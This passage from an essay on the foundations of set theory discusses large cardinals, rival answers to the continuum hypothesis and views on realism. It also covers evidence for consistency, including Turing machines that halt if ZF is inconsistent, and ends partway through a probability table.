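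Aguilera, Bagaria and Lücke regard exacting cardinals as natural large cardinals. If they are right, either the HOD Conjecture fails or some natural large cardinals are incompatible with each other. Goldberg has challenged the argument from naturalness, as Lücke and Poveda report in *On cover exacting cardinals*. His challenge uses a stronger notion that he introduced with Blue, cover exacting cardinals. This notion requires every set to belong to a set Y, of at most some fixed size, such that the embeddings for λ can also preserve membership in Y. Goldberg argues that most of the reasons for regarding exacting cardinals as natural apply equally to cover exacting cardinals. Blue and Goldberg proved that cover exacting cardinals are consistent if I0 is, but that none can exist above an extendible cardinal. Lücke and Poveda strengthened the second result by replacing the extendible cardinal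 with an ω₁-strongly compact one, a much weaker assumption.

If Goldberg is right about naturalness, two natural axioms that are each consistent can be impossible to combine in the desired order. It could then also be inconsistent for an exacting cardinal to lie above an extendible one. In that case, a set theorist who wants cardinals of both kinds above every ordinal would have to give up one kind, and comparing consistency strengths does not show which kind exists.

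## The continuum hypothesis and whether success shows truth

Consistency strength does not help settle the continuum hypothesis (CH), because ZFC with CH and ZFC with its negation are equally strong. The infinite cardinals begin with ℵ₀, the size of the set of natural numbers, followed by ℵ₁ and ℵ₂. CH says that the continuum, the number of real numbers, is ℵ₁.

Projective determinacy (PD) implies that every projective set has the perfect set property, so no projective set is a counterexample to the continuum hypothesis (CH). For this reason Koellner calls Gödel's programme for large cardinals a complete success "below" CH. But CH is about all sets of reals, including those that nobody can define, and the extrinsic evidence on that full question is divided.

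### Why large cardinals leave CH open

In 1946 Gödel considered whether large cardinal axioms could settle every question of set theory. Azriel Levy and Robert Solovay showed in 1967 that the usual large cardinal axioms cannot settle CH, because the forcing that changes whether CH holds is small compared with the cardinals.

A forcing is a partially ordered set P of conditions, each of which partly describes a new object G. Every set in the extension V[G] has a name in V, and the conditions in G determine which statements about the named sets are true. Let κ be a measurable cardinal with embedding j from V to M, and suppose P belongs to Vκ. Since j fixes every set in Vκ, it fixes P and all its conditions. We can then extend j to V[G] by sending the set named by τ to the set named by j(τ) in M[G]. By elementarity, any condition that guarantees a statement about τ also guarantees the statement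 about j(τ). The extended map is therefore an elementary embedding of V[G] with critical point κ, so κ is still measurable.

One forcing of this kind adds ℵ₂ new reals and makes CH false. Another adds no reals but adds a list of length ω₁ that contains all of them, which makes CH true. So if ZFC with a measurable cardinal is consistent, it stays consistent when either CH or its negation is added. Similar arguments work for Woodin and supercompact cardinals. Lücke and Poveda show that any forcing smaller than an exacting or ultraexacting cardinal preserves it, so these newer axioms do not settle CH either.

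Large cardinals do restrict how the generalized continuum hypothesis (GCH) can fail at larger cardinals. GCH says that for every infinite cardinal, the number of subsets of a set of that size is the next cardinal. *The generalized continuum hypothesis above a strongly compact cardinal* (You, 2026) proved that if GCH holds below a strongly compact cardinal, it holds everywhere, which answered an old question of W. Hugh Woodin's. The theorem leaves open whether GCH does hold below the strongly compact cardinal.

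### Forcing axioms and a continuum of size ℵ₂

A set of conditions is dense if every condition has an extension in it. ZFC proves that, for any countably many dense sets, some filter, a collection of mutually compatible conditions, meets them all. A forcing axiom extends this to any ℵ₁ dense sets, for some class of forcings. Matthew Foreman, Menachem Magidor and Saharon Shelah introduced Martin's Maximum (MM), which covers the widest possible class, the forcings that preserve stationary subsets of ω₁. A subset of ω₁ is stationary if it meets every closed unbounded subset of ω₁.

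MM implies that CH is false, and the proof is short. Reals can be treated as infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. Given any list of ℵ₁ reals, the conditions are the finite strings of 0s and 1s. For each real on the list, the strings that differ from it somewhere form a dense set, because any string can be extended until it differs. The strings longer than any given length also form a dense set. By MM, some filter meets all these dense sets, and its strings fit together into a real that is not on the list. So no list of ℵ₁ reals is complete. A harder argument codes every real by an ordinal below ω₂, which shows that the continuum is exactly ℵ₂.

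Woodin reached the same value from determinacy. His axiom (∗) concerns H(ω₂), the collection of sets that have at most ℵ₁ members, whose members also have at most ℵ₁ members, and so on. The axiom is that determinacy holds in L(ℝ) and that a particular forcing over L(ℝ) produces all the subsets of ω₁. Given enough large cardinals, (∗) implies that certain statements are already true if forcing can make them true. These statements have the form "for every x in H(ω₂) there is a y in H(ω₂) such that ...", where the rest mentions only x, y and their members. *Strong forcing axioms and the continuum problem* (2023) compares this with algebraically closed fields, which already contain a solution to every polynomial equation that has one in a larger field.

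For years set theorists did not know whether the two approaches were compatible, and in 2017 Ralf Schindler published "Woodin's axiom (∗), or Martin's Maximum, or both?". He and David Asperó then settled the question in *MM⁺⁺ implies (∗)* (2019, journal publication 2021). MM⁺⁺ strengthens MM by also requiring that ℵ₁ chosen names for stationary sets, when interpreted by the filter, give sets that really are stationary. The theorem connects an axiom about filters with one that came from determinacy, so it is the same kind of evidence as the links between determinacy and Woodin cardinals.

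The unification may not go much further. A stronger axiom, (∗)⁺, makes a similar claim about all sets of reals, and *Nairian Models* (Blue, Larson and Sargsyan, 2025) lists as open whether MM⁺⁺ is consistent with it. The paper obtains a restricted version of MM⁺⁺ and some further consequences of MM by forcing over new models of determinacy, but nobody knows whether this method can produce MM itself.

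### Woodin's case against CH

Around 2000 Woodin argued that CH is false. PD gives a theory of the projective sets that forcing cannot change, and he looked for an axiom that would do the same for H(ω₂). The axiom (∗) is one example. Woodin showed that every such axiom implies that CH is false, assuming that there are Woodin cardinals above every ordinal and that his Strong Ω Conjecture is true.

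Roughly, the conjecture makes it possible to define, using only sets no larger than the continuum, which statements about H(ω₂) follow from the axiom. If CH were true, all those sets would belong to H(ω₂). Truth in H(ω₂) would then be definable inside H(ω₂), contradicting Alfred Tarski's theorem that no such structure can define its own truth.

Woodin originally relied on a weaker conjecture. In a 2009 note, Koellner reported that Woodin had found an oversight in one of the proofs, and that some of the theorems now needed the stronger conjecture. Koellner thought this barely affected the case against CH, but added that it opened the way to an important new inner model.

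One can also ask why H(ω₂) is the right place to look for a complete theory. CH is equivalent to a statement of the form "there is a set A of reals such that ...", where the rest quantifies only over reals, because CH holds exactly when some set of reals codes a well-ordering of the reals in which each real has only countably many predecessors. Woodin proved in 1985 that, if strong enough large cardinals exist, every statement of this form has the same truth value in all forcing extensions in which CH is true. So CH also gives a theory that is complete in an important respect, but for a different class of statements.

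### Ultimate-L and the case for CH

Woodin later changed his mind about the continuum hypothesis. His new candidate axiom, V = Ultimate-L, is meant to describe the universe of sets in as much detail as V = L does, but without excluding large cardinals. It uses the inner model HOD, computed inside models of determinacy of the form L(A, ℝ), where A is universally Baire, meaning roughly that its definition still works after forcing. Under the axiom, there are Woodin cardinals above every ordinal, and if some stage of V has a property, then some stage of one of these HODs has it too.

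If CH were false, some early stage of V would contain a set of reals of intermediate size. By the axiom, one of the HODs would also have such a stage. But CH is true in all the HODs, so it is true in V.

The case for V = Ultimate-L depends on whether it is compatible with large cardinals. The Ultimate-L Conjecture says that if there is an extendible cardinal, then some inner model satisfies V = Ultimate-L and is close enough to V to inherit its large cardinals. If the conjecture is true, the traditional large cardinals cannot refute V = Ultimate-L the way measurable cardinals refute V = L.

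The conjecture remains unproved, as does the HOD Conjecture, which it implies. In November 2026, Hamkins and Yao's *The Contingent HOD Dichotomy* still described the HOD Conjecture as a conjecture. Lücke and Poveda call it "widely open" whether anyone can build a counterexample without assumptions that contradict ZFC. Aguilera and colleagues note that an exacting cardinal above a strongly compact one would be enough for a counterexample.

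Set theorists are also far from building the inner models that the programme needs. Blue and colleagues report that set theorists have been trying since about 1970 to build a canonical inner model with a supercompact cardinal, but existing constructions reach only a Woodin cardinal that is a limit of Woodin cardinals. Blue and colleagues also proved that ZFC cannot show that two of the standard constructions always succeed, which refutes conjectures about those methods but not the Ultimate-L Conjecture. Even in models of determinacy, set theorists only partly understand the structure of HOD. In *Measures in Nairian models, I*, Goldberg and Sargsyan (2026)

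 describe the claim that HOD in these models is always a finely structured inner model as a central conjecture, and they extend one of its known consequences to a wider family of models.

### Virtues without a common scale

| | MM⁺⁺ | V = Ultimate-L |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the continuum | ℵ₂ | ℵ₁ |
| Main attraction | Many objects that forcing could add already exist | A detailed account of the whole universe |
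| Supporting theorem | It implies (∗) | It implies CH and V = HOD |
| Main open problem | Compatibility with (∗)⁺ | The Ultimate-L Conjecture |

Both axioms imply determinacy in L(ℝ), so the disagreement begins just beyond the sets for which the extrinsic evidence was strong. For those sets, Woodin's recovery theorem ruled out any rival to determinacy that had the same consequences. No similar theorem derives a value for the continuum from generally accepted consequences.

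Set theorists who want as many objects as possible to exist have a reason to prefer MM⁺⁺, while those who want to understand the whole universe in detail have a reason to prefer V = Ultimate-L. Stability under forcing doesn't decide between these aims. V = Ultimate-L implies that every real is definable from ordinals, but forcing can add a real that is not. *On (Σ²₁)ᵘᴮ Absoluteness Between V and HOD* (2025) derives a further failure of generic absoluteness from the axiom. Such failures count against the axiom for anyone who took generic absoluteness as support for PD. Supporters can reply that no axiom makes every statement immune to forcing, and that CH itself fixes a large class of them.

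Asking which side can make sense of the other's theorems doesn't help either, since both may be able to. One can force MM⁺⁺ over a universe with CH and a supercompact cardinal. If Woodin's conjecture is right, a universe with MM⁺⁺ and an extendible cardinal has an inner model of V = Ultimate-L.

### Generic large cardinals

Foreman has proposed settling CH with generic large cardinal axioms. These resemble ordinary large cardinal axioms, but the elementary embedding exists only in a forcing extension of V, so its critical point can be as small as ω₁ or ω₂. The axioms therefore apply directly to the set sizes that matter for CH.

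Suppose, for example, that a forcing that adds no reals produces an elementary embedding j from V to M with critical point ω₂. If CH were false, there would be a list r of ω₂ different reals. Let x be the real at position ω₂ in the longer list j(r). Since the forcing adds no reals, x is in V and j(x) = x. Since x is on j(r), by elementarity it is also on r, at some position β below ω₂. But then x is also at position β in j(r), which contradicts the fact that j(r) has no repetitions, so CH must be true.

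Monroe Eskew argued against Foreman's proposal in *Generic Large Cardinals as Axioms* (2020), claiming that attractive axioms of this kind contradict one another. One such conflict concerns CH. The nonstationary ideal on ω₁ is saturated if every family of stationary subsets of ω₁ whose pairwise intersections are nonstationary has at most ℵ₁ members. Forcing then produces an embedding with critical point ω₁. Woodin proved that if this ideal is saturated and there is a measurable cardinal, CH is false. So this assumption cannot be combined with the embedding at ω₂, although each is consistent if suitable ordinary large cardinals are.

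A defender of generic large cardinals could choose between such axioms by the simplicity of the forcing or the strength of the embedding, but would need a separate argument for choosing that way. The resemblance to ordinary large cardinals supports both sides equally, so it cannot justify either one.

### A history in which CH became an axiom

In *How the continuum hypothesis could have been a fundamental axiom*, Hamkins (2024) imagines that Newton and Leibniz had been slightly clearer about infinitesimals. They describe a second realm of numbers, the hyperreals, which extends the real numbers. They adopt two informal principles, that infinitesimals fill every conceivable gap between numbers and that both realms obey the same fundamental laws. Abraham Robinson made ideas like these rigorous in the 1960s, so the imagined mathematicians would have met no basic obstacle. The hyperreals would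 have become as familiar as the complex numbers.

Later mathematicians would have wanted to know exactly which structure they were talking about. For the real numbers there is a good answer, because any two complete ordered fields are isomorphic. For the hyperreals, the natural requirement is countable saturation: whenever one increasing sequence of numbers lies entirely below a decreasing sequence, some number lies between them. If CH is true, any two countably saturated real-closed fields of the size of the continuum are isomorphic. (A field is real-closed if it obeys the same algebraic laws as the real numbers.)

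The proof matches the two fields one element at a time. At any stage before ω₁, only countably many elements have partners, so a new element of one field falls into a gap described by countably many others. Saturation provides an element in the corresponding gap of the other field. If CH is true, each field has only ℵ₁ elements, so ω₁ steps are enough to match them all. Otherwise, ω₁ steps are not enough, and uniqueness can fail.

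Hamkins concludes that the imagined mathematicians would have adopted CH as a fundamental axiom, needed to make sense of the ideas behind calculus. He considers our own history stranger than theirs, and cites Gödel's remark that it would one day seem very odd that an exact theory of infinitesimals came three centuries after the calculus.

Calculus would not have needed the uniqueness theorem, however. Since all the hyperreal fields obey the same laws as the real numbers, they give the same theorems about derivatives and integrals, whether or not they are isomorphic. Mathematicians could also have picked out a particular hyperreal field without CH, since Vladimir Kanovei and Saharon Shelah showed in 2004 that ZFC is enough to define one. The imagined mathematicians would have needed CH only if they insisted on a characterization like the one for the real numbers.

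Still, the story is plausible enough to show that agreement on an axiom may depend on the order of discovery. If mathematicians had adopted CH early because it was useful, it would have come to seem part of the concept of set, and later mathematicians might have regarded models in which it fails as curiosities.

The story is a weaker challenge to PD. Mathematicians who accepted CH could still prove the theorems that link Woodin cardinals with determinacy, because those theorems don't depend on CH. They would also still have to decide whether definable sets ought to be regular. The order of discovery can affect which axioms people find natural, but not which theorems connect them, so agreement based on such theorems is better evidence than agreement based on habit.

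### Realism about sets

Gödel, Martin and Woodin hold that axioms describe a universe of sets that exists independently of us, so fruitfulness can be evidence of truth, as it is in physics. Their best argument is that determinacy could have led to a contradiction or to a chaotic theory of the projective sets, and its truth would explain why it did neither.

This explanation doesn't extend to CH. Because forcing preserves arithmetical truth, adding CH to ZFC with a measurable cardinal gives the same arithmetical theorems as adding its negation, so no calculation could favour either side. A realist can still believe CH has an answer but needs some other reason to think fruitfulness would reveal it.

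John Steel, who shares much of the realist outlook, takes this seriously. *Are Large Cardinal Axioms Restrictive?* (Barton, 2023) quotes him as saying that the goal is to "maximize interpretive power" so that set theory can accommodate all of mathematics. This goal supports large cardinal axioms but doesn't favor CH or its negation, since forcing lets a theory with either one interpret a theory with the other. Steel has suggested that CH may have a definite meaning only if the universes related by forcing share a distinguished core, which V = Ultimate-L would provide.

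The analogy with science is open to doubt even for large cardinals. In *Axiomatization and Incompleteness in Arithmetic and Set Theory*, Wrigley (2019) reconstructs Gödel's realism as the view that mathematical objects exist because of facts about the concepts they fall under, and argues that this view does not support justifying large cardinals by the methods of natural science. If facts about a concept make sets exist, it is unclear why an axiom's usefulness should be evidence of what the concept contains. Wrigley suggests that a modified realism might still support this kind of justification. A realist can also drop Gödel's account of concepts and rely on the success of the axioms alone, but this leaves unexplained why success is evidence of truth.

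### Maddy's naturalism

Penelope Maddy rejects the demand for such an explanation. On her naturalist view, set theorists should judge axioms by how well they serve the goals of set theory, and philosophers have no higher standpoint from which to correct them. In *Defending the Axioms* (2011) she describes two ways of understanding set theory practised this way. A thin realist says that sets exist and are just the kind of thing we can learn about through set-theoretic methods. An arealist uses the same methods without claiming that sets exist or that the axioms are true. Maddy argues that nothing in the practice favours one description over the other.

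Maddy's strongest support comes from history. Mathematicians accepted the axiom of choice because of what it did for mathematics, and philosophical objections to it had little lasting effect. But if goals decide which axioms to adopt, a community with different goals could reasonably adopt different axioms, as in Hamkins's story. Maddy replies that goals are not arbitrary, since mathematical depth is objective and mathematicians discover which concepts lead to it. That reply would help with CH only if one side turned out to be much deeper than the other, and both have already produced deep theorems.

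### Can large cardinals be restrictive?

Barton takes the criterion Maddy used to judge V = L restrictive and applies it to large cardinals themselves. In doing so, Barton distinguishes the aim of having as many sets as possible from the aim of being able to interpret as much mathematics as possible, which is easy to confuse with it.

Sy-David Friedman's proposed axiom, the Inner Model Hypothesis, serves the first aim. It says that if a sentence is true in an inner model of some outer model of V, it is true in some inner model of V. *On the consistency strength of the Inner Model Hypothesis* (2007) gives two consequences. The first is that for some real R, no stage of L[R], the model built like L from R, satisfies ZFC. The second is that there are inner models with many measurable cardinals. The first consequence is incompatible with PD. It also rules out inaccessible cardinals in V, because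 if κ were inaccessible, stage κ of L[R] would satisfy ZFC.

Barton uses a version of the principle that is restricted to outer models obtained by forcing with classes of conditions and can be stated in a standard theory of classes. By Maddy's criterion, many theories with large cardinals are restrictive compared with theories that include this principle. Under the principle, V has no large cardinals, but they survive in inner models, where set theorists can still study them. Theories with the principle also rank above some weakened forcing axioms by this criterion, although both have similar motivations.

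A supporter of large cardinals can object that V is supposed to contain all sets, so there are no outer models to compare it with. Barton's version avoids part of this objection by describing the extensions through forcing. A supporter can also reply that the criterion is faulty if a theory without inaccessible cardinals counts as more generous than one with them. That is reasonable, but a supporter who says this can no longer use Maddy's criterion as a neutral test, and the criterion was a main argument against V = L. Barton does not reject large cardinals. They can still be used to measure consistency strength and guide the construction of inner models, though Barton leaves open what happens to their role in proving determinacy.

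### Feferman's doubts about new axioms

Solomon Feferman denied that CH is a definite mathematical problem. In *Does Mathematics Need New Axioms?* (1999), he argued that the idea of an arbitrary subset of an infinite set is inherently vague. Any attempt to make it precise, such as allowing only definable subsets, replaces it with a different idea. He also argued that science needs very little set theory, because a system no stronger than PA is enough for nearly all the mathematics that scientists use.

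Feferman proposed a formal test of definiteness. It uses a system that allows classical reasoning about the natural numbers and the real numbers, but does not assume that every statement about arbitrary sets of reals is true or false. He conjectured that this system cannot prove "CH or not CH", and Michael Rathjen proved the conjecture in 2016. The theorem makes Feferman's position precise, but does not show that it is correct, because the disputed statements are exactly the ones that the system does not assume to be true or false.

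The standard reply is that second-order logic, in which one can quantify over all subsets of a domain, does fix an answer. Zermelo showed in 1930 that any two models of second-order ZFC agree as far as the shorter one extends, so they agree about CH. But this argument relies on the notion of "all subsets", which Feferman considered vague. A better reply is that his doubt is hard to confine to sets of real numbers. A real number is in effect an arbitrary set of natural numbers, so someone who trusts that notion needs a reason to distrust arbitrary sets of real numbers. Feferman accepted this and was doubtful about arbitrary sets of natural numbers too. Koellner observes that there are many coherent positions between accepting only basic arithmetic and accepting the highest levels of set theory, and that it is hard to argue someone out of one position and into another.

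### Hamkins's multiverse

Hamkins agrees that CH has no single answer, but he thinks this is because set theorists understand it so well. They know how to build universes where CH is true and universes where it is false, how to move between them, and how to control other properties on the way. He holds that all these universes are real, and that this knowledge is the answer to the continuum problem.

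He also predicts that nobody will find what he calls the dream solution, an obviously true new axiom that settles CH. If an axiom implied that CH is false, set theorists would doubt it, because they have worked in universes where CH is true and those seemed perfectly good universes of sets. They would doubt an axiom that implied CH for the same kind of reason.

But familiarity has not always had this effect. Set theorists know L very well, and most of them still reject V = L. They also work with models in which the axiom of choice fails, without giving up choice. In Hamkins's own story, people accept CH and could later have learned to force its negation. So the argument supports a prediction about how today's set theorists will react to a new axiom, but it doesn't show that CH has no answer. It also doesn't count against an axiom that people accept gradually because of its consequences, since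 nobody would need to find such an axiom obvious.

Koellner's position lies between Hamkins's and Woodin's. As Cheng describes it, Koellner thinks there is a compelling case for determinacy in L(ℝ) but leaves open whether incompatible theories are equally legitimate at the level of CH. He would accept pluralism only as a "last resort", if mathematicians discovered a split that no theoretical reason could resolve. Proving the Ultimate-L Conjecture would strengthen the case for CH without making MM⁺⁺ less attractive, while refuting it would remove the main argument that V = Ultimate-L is compatible with all the traditional large cardinals.

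## Evidence that a theory is consistent from failure to refute it

The arguments about CH matter only if the theories on each side are consistent. If ZFC is consistent, neither ZFC nor any weaker theory can prove that it is. Mathematicians often say they trust ZFC because people have used it for a century without finding a contradiction. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely someone would have been to find a contradiction if there were one.

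### Theories that turned out to be inconsistent

Logicians have refuted several theories that serious researchers proposed.

| Theory | Proposed | Refuted | Time it stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottlob Frege's logical system for arithmetic | 1893 | Bertrand Russell, 1902 | 9 years |
| Alonzo Church's foundation for logic | 1932 | Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser, 1935 | 3 years |
| W. V. Quine's *Mathematical Logic* | 1940 | Rosser, 1942 | 2 years |
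| William Reinhardt's axiom, added to ZFC | 1967 | Kenneth Kunen, 1971 | 4 years |
| Per Martin-Löf's first type theory | 1971 | Jean-Yves Girard, 1972 | 1 year |

Frege assumed in effect that every property determines a set. Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. This set would be a member of itself exactly when it is not, which is a contradiction. Russell's letter describing it reached Frege while the second volume of Frege's *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* was in press.

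Quine's system had both sets and classes, and one of its axioms allowed too many classes to be sets. Rosser used that axiom to show that the ordinals form a set. The length of their ordering would then be an ordinal larger than every ordinal, including itself, which is impossible. Hao Wang repaired the axiom in 1950.

In a type theory every object has a type, and Martin-Löf's 1971 version had a type of all types, including itself. Girard used this to derive a contradiction similar to Rosser's. Martin-Löf had also given a proof that every computation in the system ends, which would have implied consistency, but the proof relied on the same assumption about types and so was no more trustworthy than that assumption.

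None of these theories lasted a decade, whereas mathematicians have used versions of PA since 1889 and ZFC since the 1920s. This comparison favours PA and ZFC, but the table can include only theories whose contradictions somebody found. An inconsistent theory whose contradictions are all too long for people to discover would still be in use or under study.

Apart from Reinhardt's axiom, the theories in the table failed because each allowed some collection or operation to apply to itself too freely. Zermelo designed his axioms to avoid this, so these failures are weaker evidence against ZFC than one would expect from their number. Reinhardt's axiom is more worrying because it continued a series of axioms that set theorists still accept.

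### Kunen's theorem

Kunen proved that ZFC rules out Reinhardt's elementary embedding j of V into itself. The following proof is due to Woodin.

Let κ be the critical point of j, and let λ be the limit of the sequence κ, j(κ), j(j(κ)) and so on. Applying j to this sequence only removes its first term, so j fixes λ and therefore also λ⁺, the next cardinal after λ. Let S be the set of ordinals below λ⁺ that are limits of increasing sequences of length ω. Solovay proved, using the axiom of choice, that S can be divided into κ disjoint sets that are stationary in λ⁺, meaning that each meets every closed unbounded subset of λ⁺. Call these sets S(ξ), one for each ordinal ξ below κ.

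Applying j to this list gives a longer list of disjoint stationary sets T(ξ), one for each ξ below j(κ), whose union is S. Since κ is below j(κ), the list includes a set T(κ). The next step is to find an ordinal in T(κ) that j does not move.

The ordinals α for which j sends everything below α to something below α form a closed unbounded set, so T(κ) contains one of them. This α is the limit of a sequence α₀, α₁, α₂, …, so j(α) is the limit of j(α₀), j(α₁), j(α₂), …. Each j(αₙ) is below α, so j(α) = α.

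Because α is in S, it belongs to S(ξ) for some ξ below κ. Since j moves neither α nor ξ, applying j shows that α belongs to T(ξ). But α also belongs to T(κ), which has no members in common with T(ξ). This is a contradiction, so there is no such embedding.

Nobody knows whether the contradiction can be derived without choice. Rupert McCallum posted a claimed proof in January 2026 that Reinhardt's axiom is inconsistent with ZF, but found an error and withdrew it in August. Farmer Schlutzenberg has shown that part of Kunen's result does depend on choice, provided that I0 is consistent with ZFC. In that case, ZF is consistent with an embedding of Vλ+2 into itself that moves something, where λ is defined as above.

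Kunen's refutation did not affect the smaller large cardinals, but it showed that an axiom can look like the natural next step in a series and still be inconsistent. This is a reason to be cautious about new axioms near the top of the hierarchy, but not about PA.

### Nelson's claim and Woodin's prediction

Edward Nelson, a mathematician at Princeton, doubted that the induction axioms of PA were legitimate. In September 2011 he announced a proof that PA is inconsistent. His argument used Gregory Chaitin's theorem on the complexity of a string of digits, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Every consistent theory with enough arithmetic has a limit, and the theory cannot prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds that limit. Nelson used a series of theories and needed a single limit to work for all of them. Terence Tao and Daniel Tausk independently pointed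 out that the limit depends on the theory, and Nelson withdrew the claim within days.

The episode shows that experts will quickly examine a serious claim of inconsistency, even one about a theory that almost everybody trusts. It gives little information about how hard a real contradiction would be to find.

In *The Transfinite Universe* (2011), Woodin predicted that within the next 10,000 years nobody will find a contradiction in ZFC plus the axiom that infinitely many Woodin cardinals exist. He stressed that this is a prediction about the physical world, since it concerns what people and computers will produce. He based it on a conception of the universe of sets in which these cardinals exist, and he challenged sceptics to explain how they could make the same prediction with confidence.

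A sceptic can answer that consistency is enough for the prediction to succeed, and that one could predict just as safely that no contradiction will be found from V = L. The prediction could succeed even if the theory is inconsistent, provided that every proof of a contradiction is too long to find. Still, a single proof could show Woodin to be wrong, a risk he would not have taken by defending large cardinals on purely philosophical grounds.

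### How a machine can search for a contradiction

A Turing machine is a simple computer that works on an endless tape of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At each moment it is in one of finitely many states. The state and the symbol in the current cell determine what the machine writes, which way it moves along the tape, and whether it halts or enters another state. The number of states measures the length of the machine's program. The tape starts with 0 in every cell, so none of the program is stored there.

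Stefan O'Rear built a 748-state machine that halts if and only if ZF is inconsistent. *The Undecidability of BB(748)* (Riebel, 2023) explains its design. The machine goes through the natural numbers in order and decodes each one as a list of proof steps. Each step consists of four numbers, the first of which selects a rule of inference or an axiom, while the others supply details such as which formula to insert. For example, a first number of 1 selects the rule that derives B from A and "if A then B".

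The machine keeps a list of the formulas it has derived. If a step breaks the rules, the machine adds the harmless formula x = x instead. It halts if it ever derives x ∈ x, which would mean that every set is a member of itself. ZF proves that some set is not a member of itself, so a theory that derives both is inconsistent.

To save states, O'Rear left out the axiom of regularity, which says that every nonempty set has a member that shares no members with it. Ligocki and House explain in letters why this omission does not affect whether the machine halts. If ZF proves a contradiction, one can rewrite the proof so that every "for all sets" means "for all sets that appear at some stage Vα". ZF without regularity can prove the rewritten version of every ZF axiom, so the rewritten proof gives a contradiction in that theory too. The same argument with L in place of the stages Vα shows that any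 contradiction in ZFC gives one in ZF, so the machine also tests ZFC.

If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZF cannot prove this, since it would then prove its own consistency.

### From 7,910 states to 215

In a 2015 master's thesis, *A relatively small turing machine whose behavior is independent of set theory*, Adam Yedidia described a machine with 340,943 states whose behaviour ZFC cannot settle if ZFC is consistent. By May 2016 Yedidia and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had reduced this to 7,910 states. Their machine looks for a counterexample to a combinatorial statement of Harvey Friedman's rather than searching directly for contradictions, and it runs forever if a certain large cardinal theory is consistent. If it halted, that stronger theory would be inconsistent, but ZFC might still be consistent. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* notes that Friedman has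 not published a proof of the result the machine relies on.

O'Rear's machines avoid this dependence by checking proofs in set theory. The wiki lists the later records as follows.

| States | Date | Who found the machine | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,919, then 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | |
| 745 | 2023 | Johannes Riebel | |
| 643, then 636 | July and August 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | |
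| 588, 549, then 432 | July and August 2025 | Andrew J. Wade | |
| 335 | October 11, 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid | |
| 254 | October 13, 2026 | Mira | ChatGPT helped find it; Claude helped Ketchersid formalize it |
| 230 | October 19, 2026 | Elliot Glazer | ChatGPT helped find it; GPT and Claude helped formalize it |
| 215 | October 21, 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | Claude helped formalize it |

The record fell by half in ten days in October 2026 and still stood at 215 in early November. About five weeks before the first of these improvements, theHigherGeometer (2026) had suggested on the social network Mathstodon that AI companies should pay for work on the problem. Part of the reduction came from testing simpler theories. theHigherGeometer notes that Glazer's machine works with a very small theory, apparently with a single axiom schema, that is equiconsistent with ZFC.

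AI also made the results more reliable. Ligocki thought the machines down to 432 states were believable but might contain small bugs, because nobody had formally verified them. The last three machines in the table come with proofs in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. These proofs confirm that the machines test what their designers intended, but not that the machines run forever.

In February 2026 Matthew House built a 372-state machine that tests PA and a 493-state machine that tests ZFC with arbitrarily large subtle cardinals, which are much smaller than measurable cardinals. The later 215-state machine for ZF also works for PA with fewer states, because PA cannot prove that a machine testing ZF runs forever. Aaronson has conjectured that 20 states are enough for ZF and 10 for PA.

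In November 2026 a contributor to the wiki used GPT-6 Astra to find a 192-state machine that halts if and only if New Foundations, a set theory Quine proposed in 1937, is inconsistent. New Foundations has a set of all sets, and it blocks Russell's paradox by restricting which formulas can define a set. A formula is allowed only if its variables can be assigned levels so that y is one level above x wherever "x is a member of y" appears, which rules out "x is not a member of x".

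For decades nobody knew whether New Foundations was consistent. Randall Holmes and Sky Wilshaw settled the question in 2024 with a proof that they and others checked in Lean. Wilshaw and Dillies describe the project in *New Foundations is consistent*. According to a wiki passage quoted by theHigherGeometer, GPT-6 Astra found the idea for a different argument, and Claude Fable 5.2 turned it into Lean code. This argument shows that New Foundations has the same strength as a much better understood theory of sets arranged in levels.

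ZF can prove that this weaker theory is consistent, so it can also prove that the 192-state machine runs forever. The machine therefore does not improve the record for ZF, despite having fewer states. No one refuted New Foundations in the 87 years before it was proved consistent, which gives the inductive argument some support.

### Why running the machine shows almost nothing

Aaronson and Yedidia ran their machines for about a day, and none halted. In *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, Aaronson warns readers not to treat this as evidence. A machine made with the same tools to test whether all square numbers are below 5 took more than an hour to reach 9 and halt.

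O'Rear's coding combines two numbers into one with Georg Cantor's pairing function, which roughly squares the larger number. Each proof step needs four such codings, so it multiplies the number of digits in the code by about 16. The code of a typical ten-step proof has billions of digits. A machine that tries numbers in order could not reach such a code in the lifetime of the universe, and a formal contradiction in ZF would need far more than ten steps.

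Even a faster machine could run for an extremely long time before halting. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting n-state machine can take before it stops. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, one six-state machine halts after more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps. Here 10↑↑8 is a tower of eight 10s, each the exponent of the one below. The value of that tower is the number of 10s in a second tower, whose value is the number of 10s in a third. The value of the third tower is 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) reports that it is physically impossible to write such numbers out in standard notation.

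If the 215-state machine ran for more than BB(215) steps, it would never halt, and ZF would be consistent. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) uses this connection to treat exact busy beaver values as axioms that carry information about consistency. But BB(215) is far larger than BB(6), and ZF cannot prove its value. If the machine halted during a run of practical length, that would show ZF is inconsistent, but we should expect it to keep running that long whether or not ZF is consistent.

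Running a machine can't show that it never halts, but a proof can. Aaronson's *Three announcements* reported a 744-state machine that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. The Lean proof of the hypothesis published in November 2026 shows that this machine runs forever.

### The probability of an undiscovered contradiction

Let d be the probability that someone would have found a contradiction by now if the theory were inconsistent. Suppose that, before looking at the record, a person considers consistency and inconsistency equally likely. There are then two ways for the present situation to arise:

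- The theory is consistent, with probability 1/2, and no one finds a contradiction.
- The theory is inconsistent but no one has found a contradiction, with probability (1 − d)/2.

The probability of inconsistency is the second divided by the sum of the two, which is (1 − d)/(2 − d). This is about 0.33 for d = 0.5 and about 0.09 for d = 0.9. If the only evidence were a short run of a Turing machine, d would be practically 0 and the probability would stay at 0.5.

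More generally, failing to find a contradiction multiplies the odds of inconsistency by 1 − d. The table gives the resulting probability of inconsistency for three starting points.

| d | Starting at 0.1 | Starting at 0.5 | Starting at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
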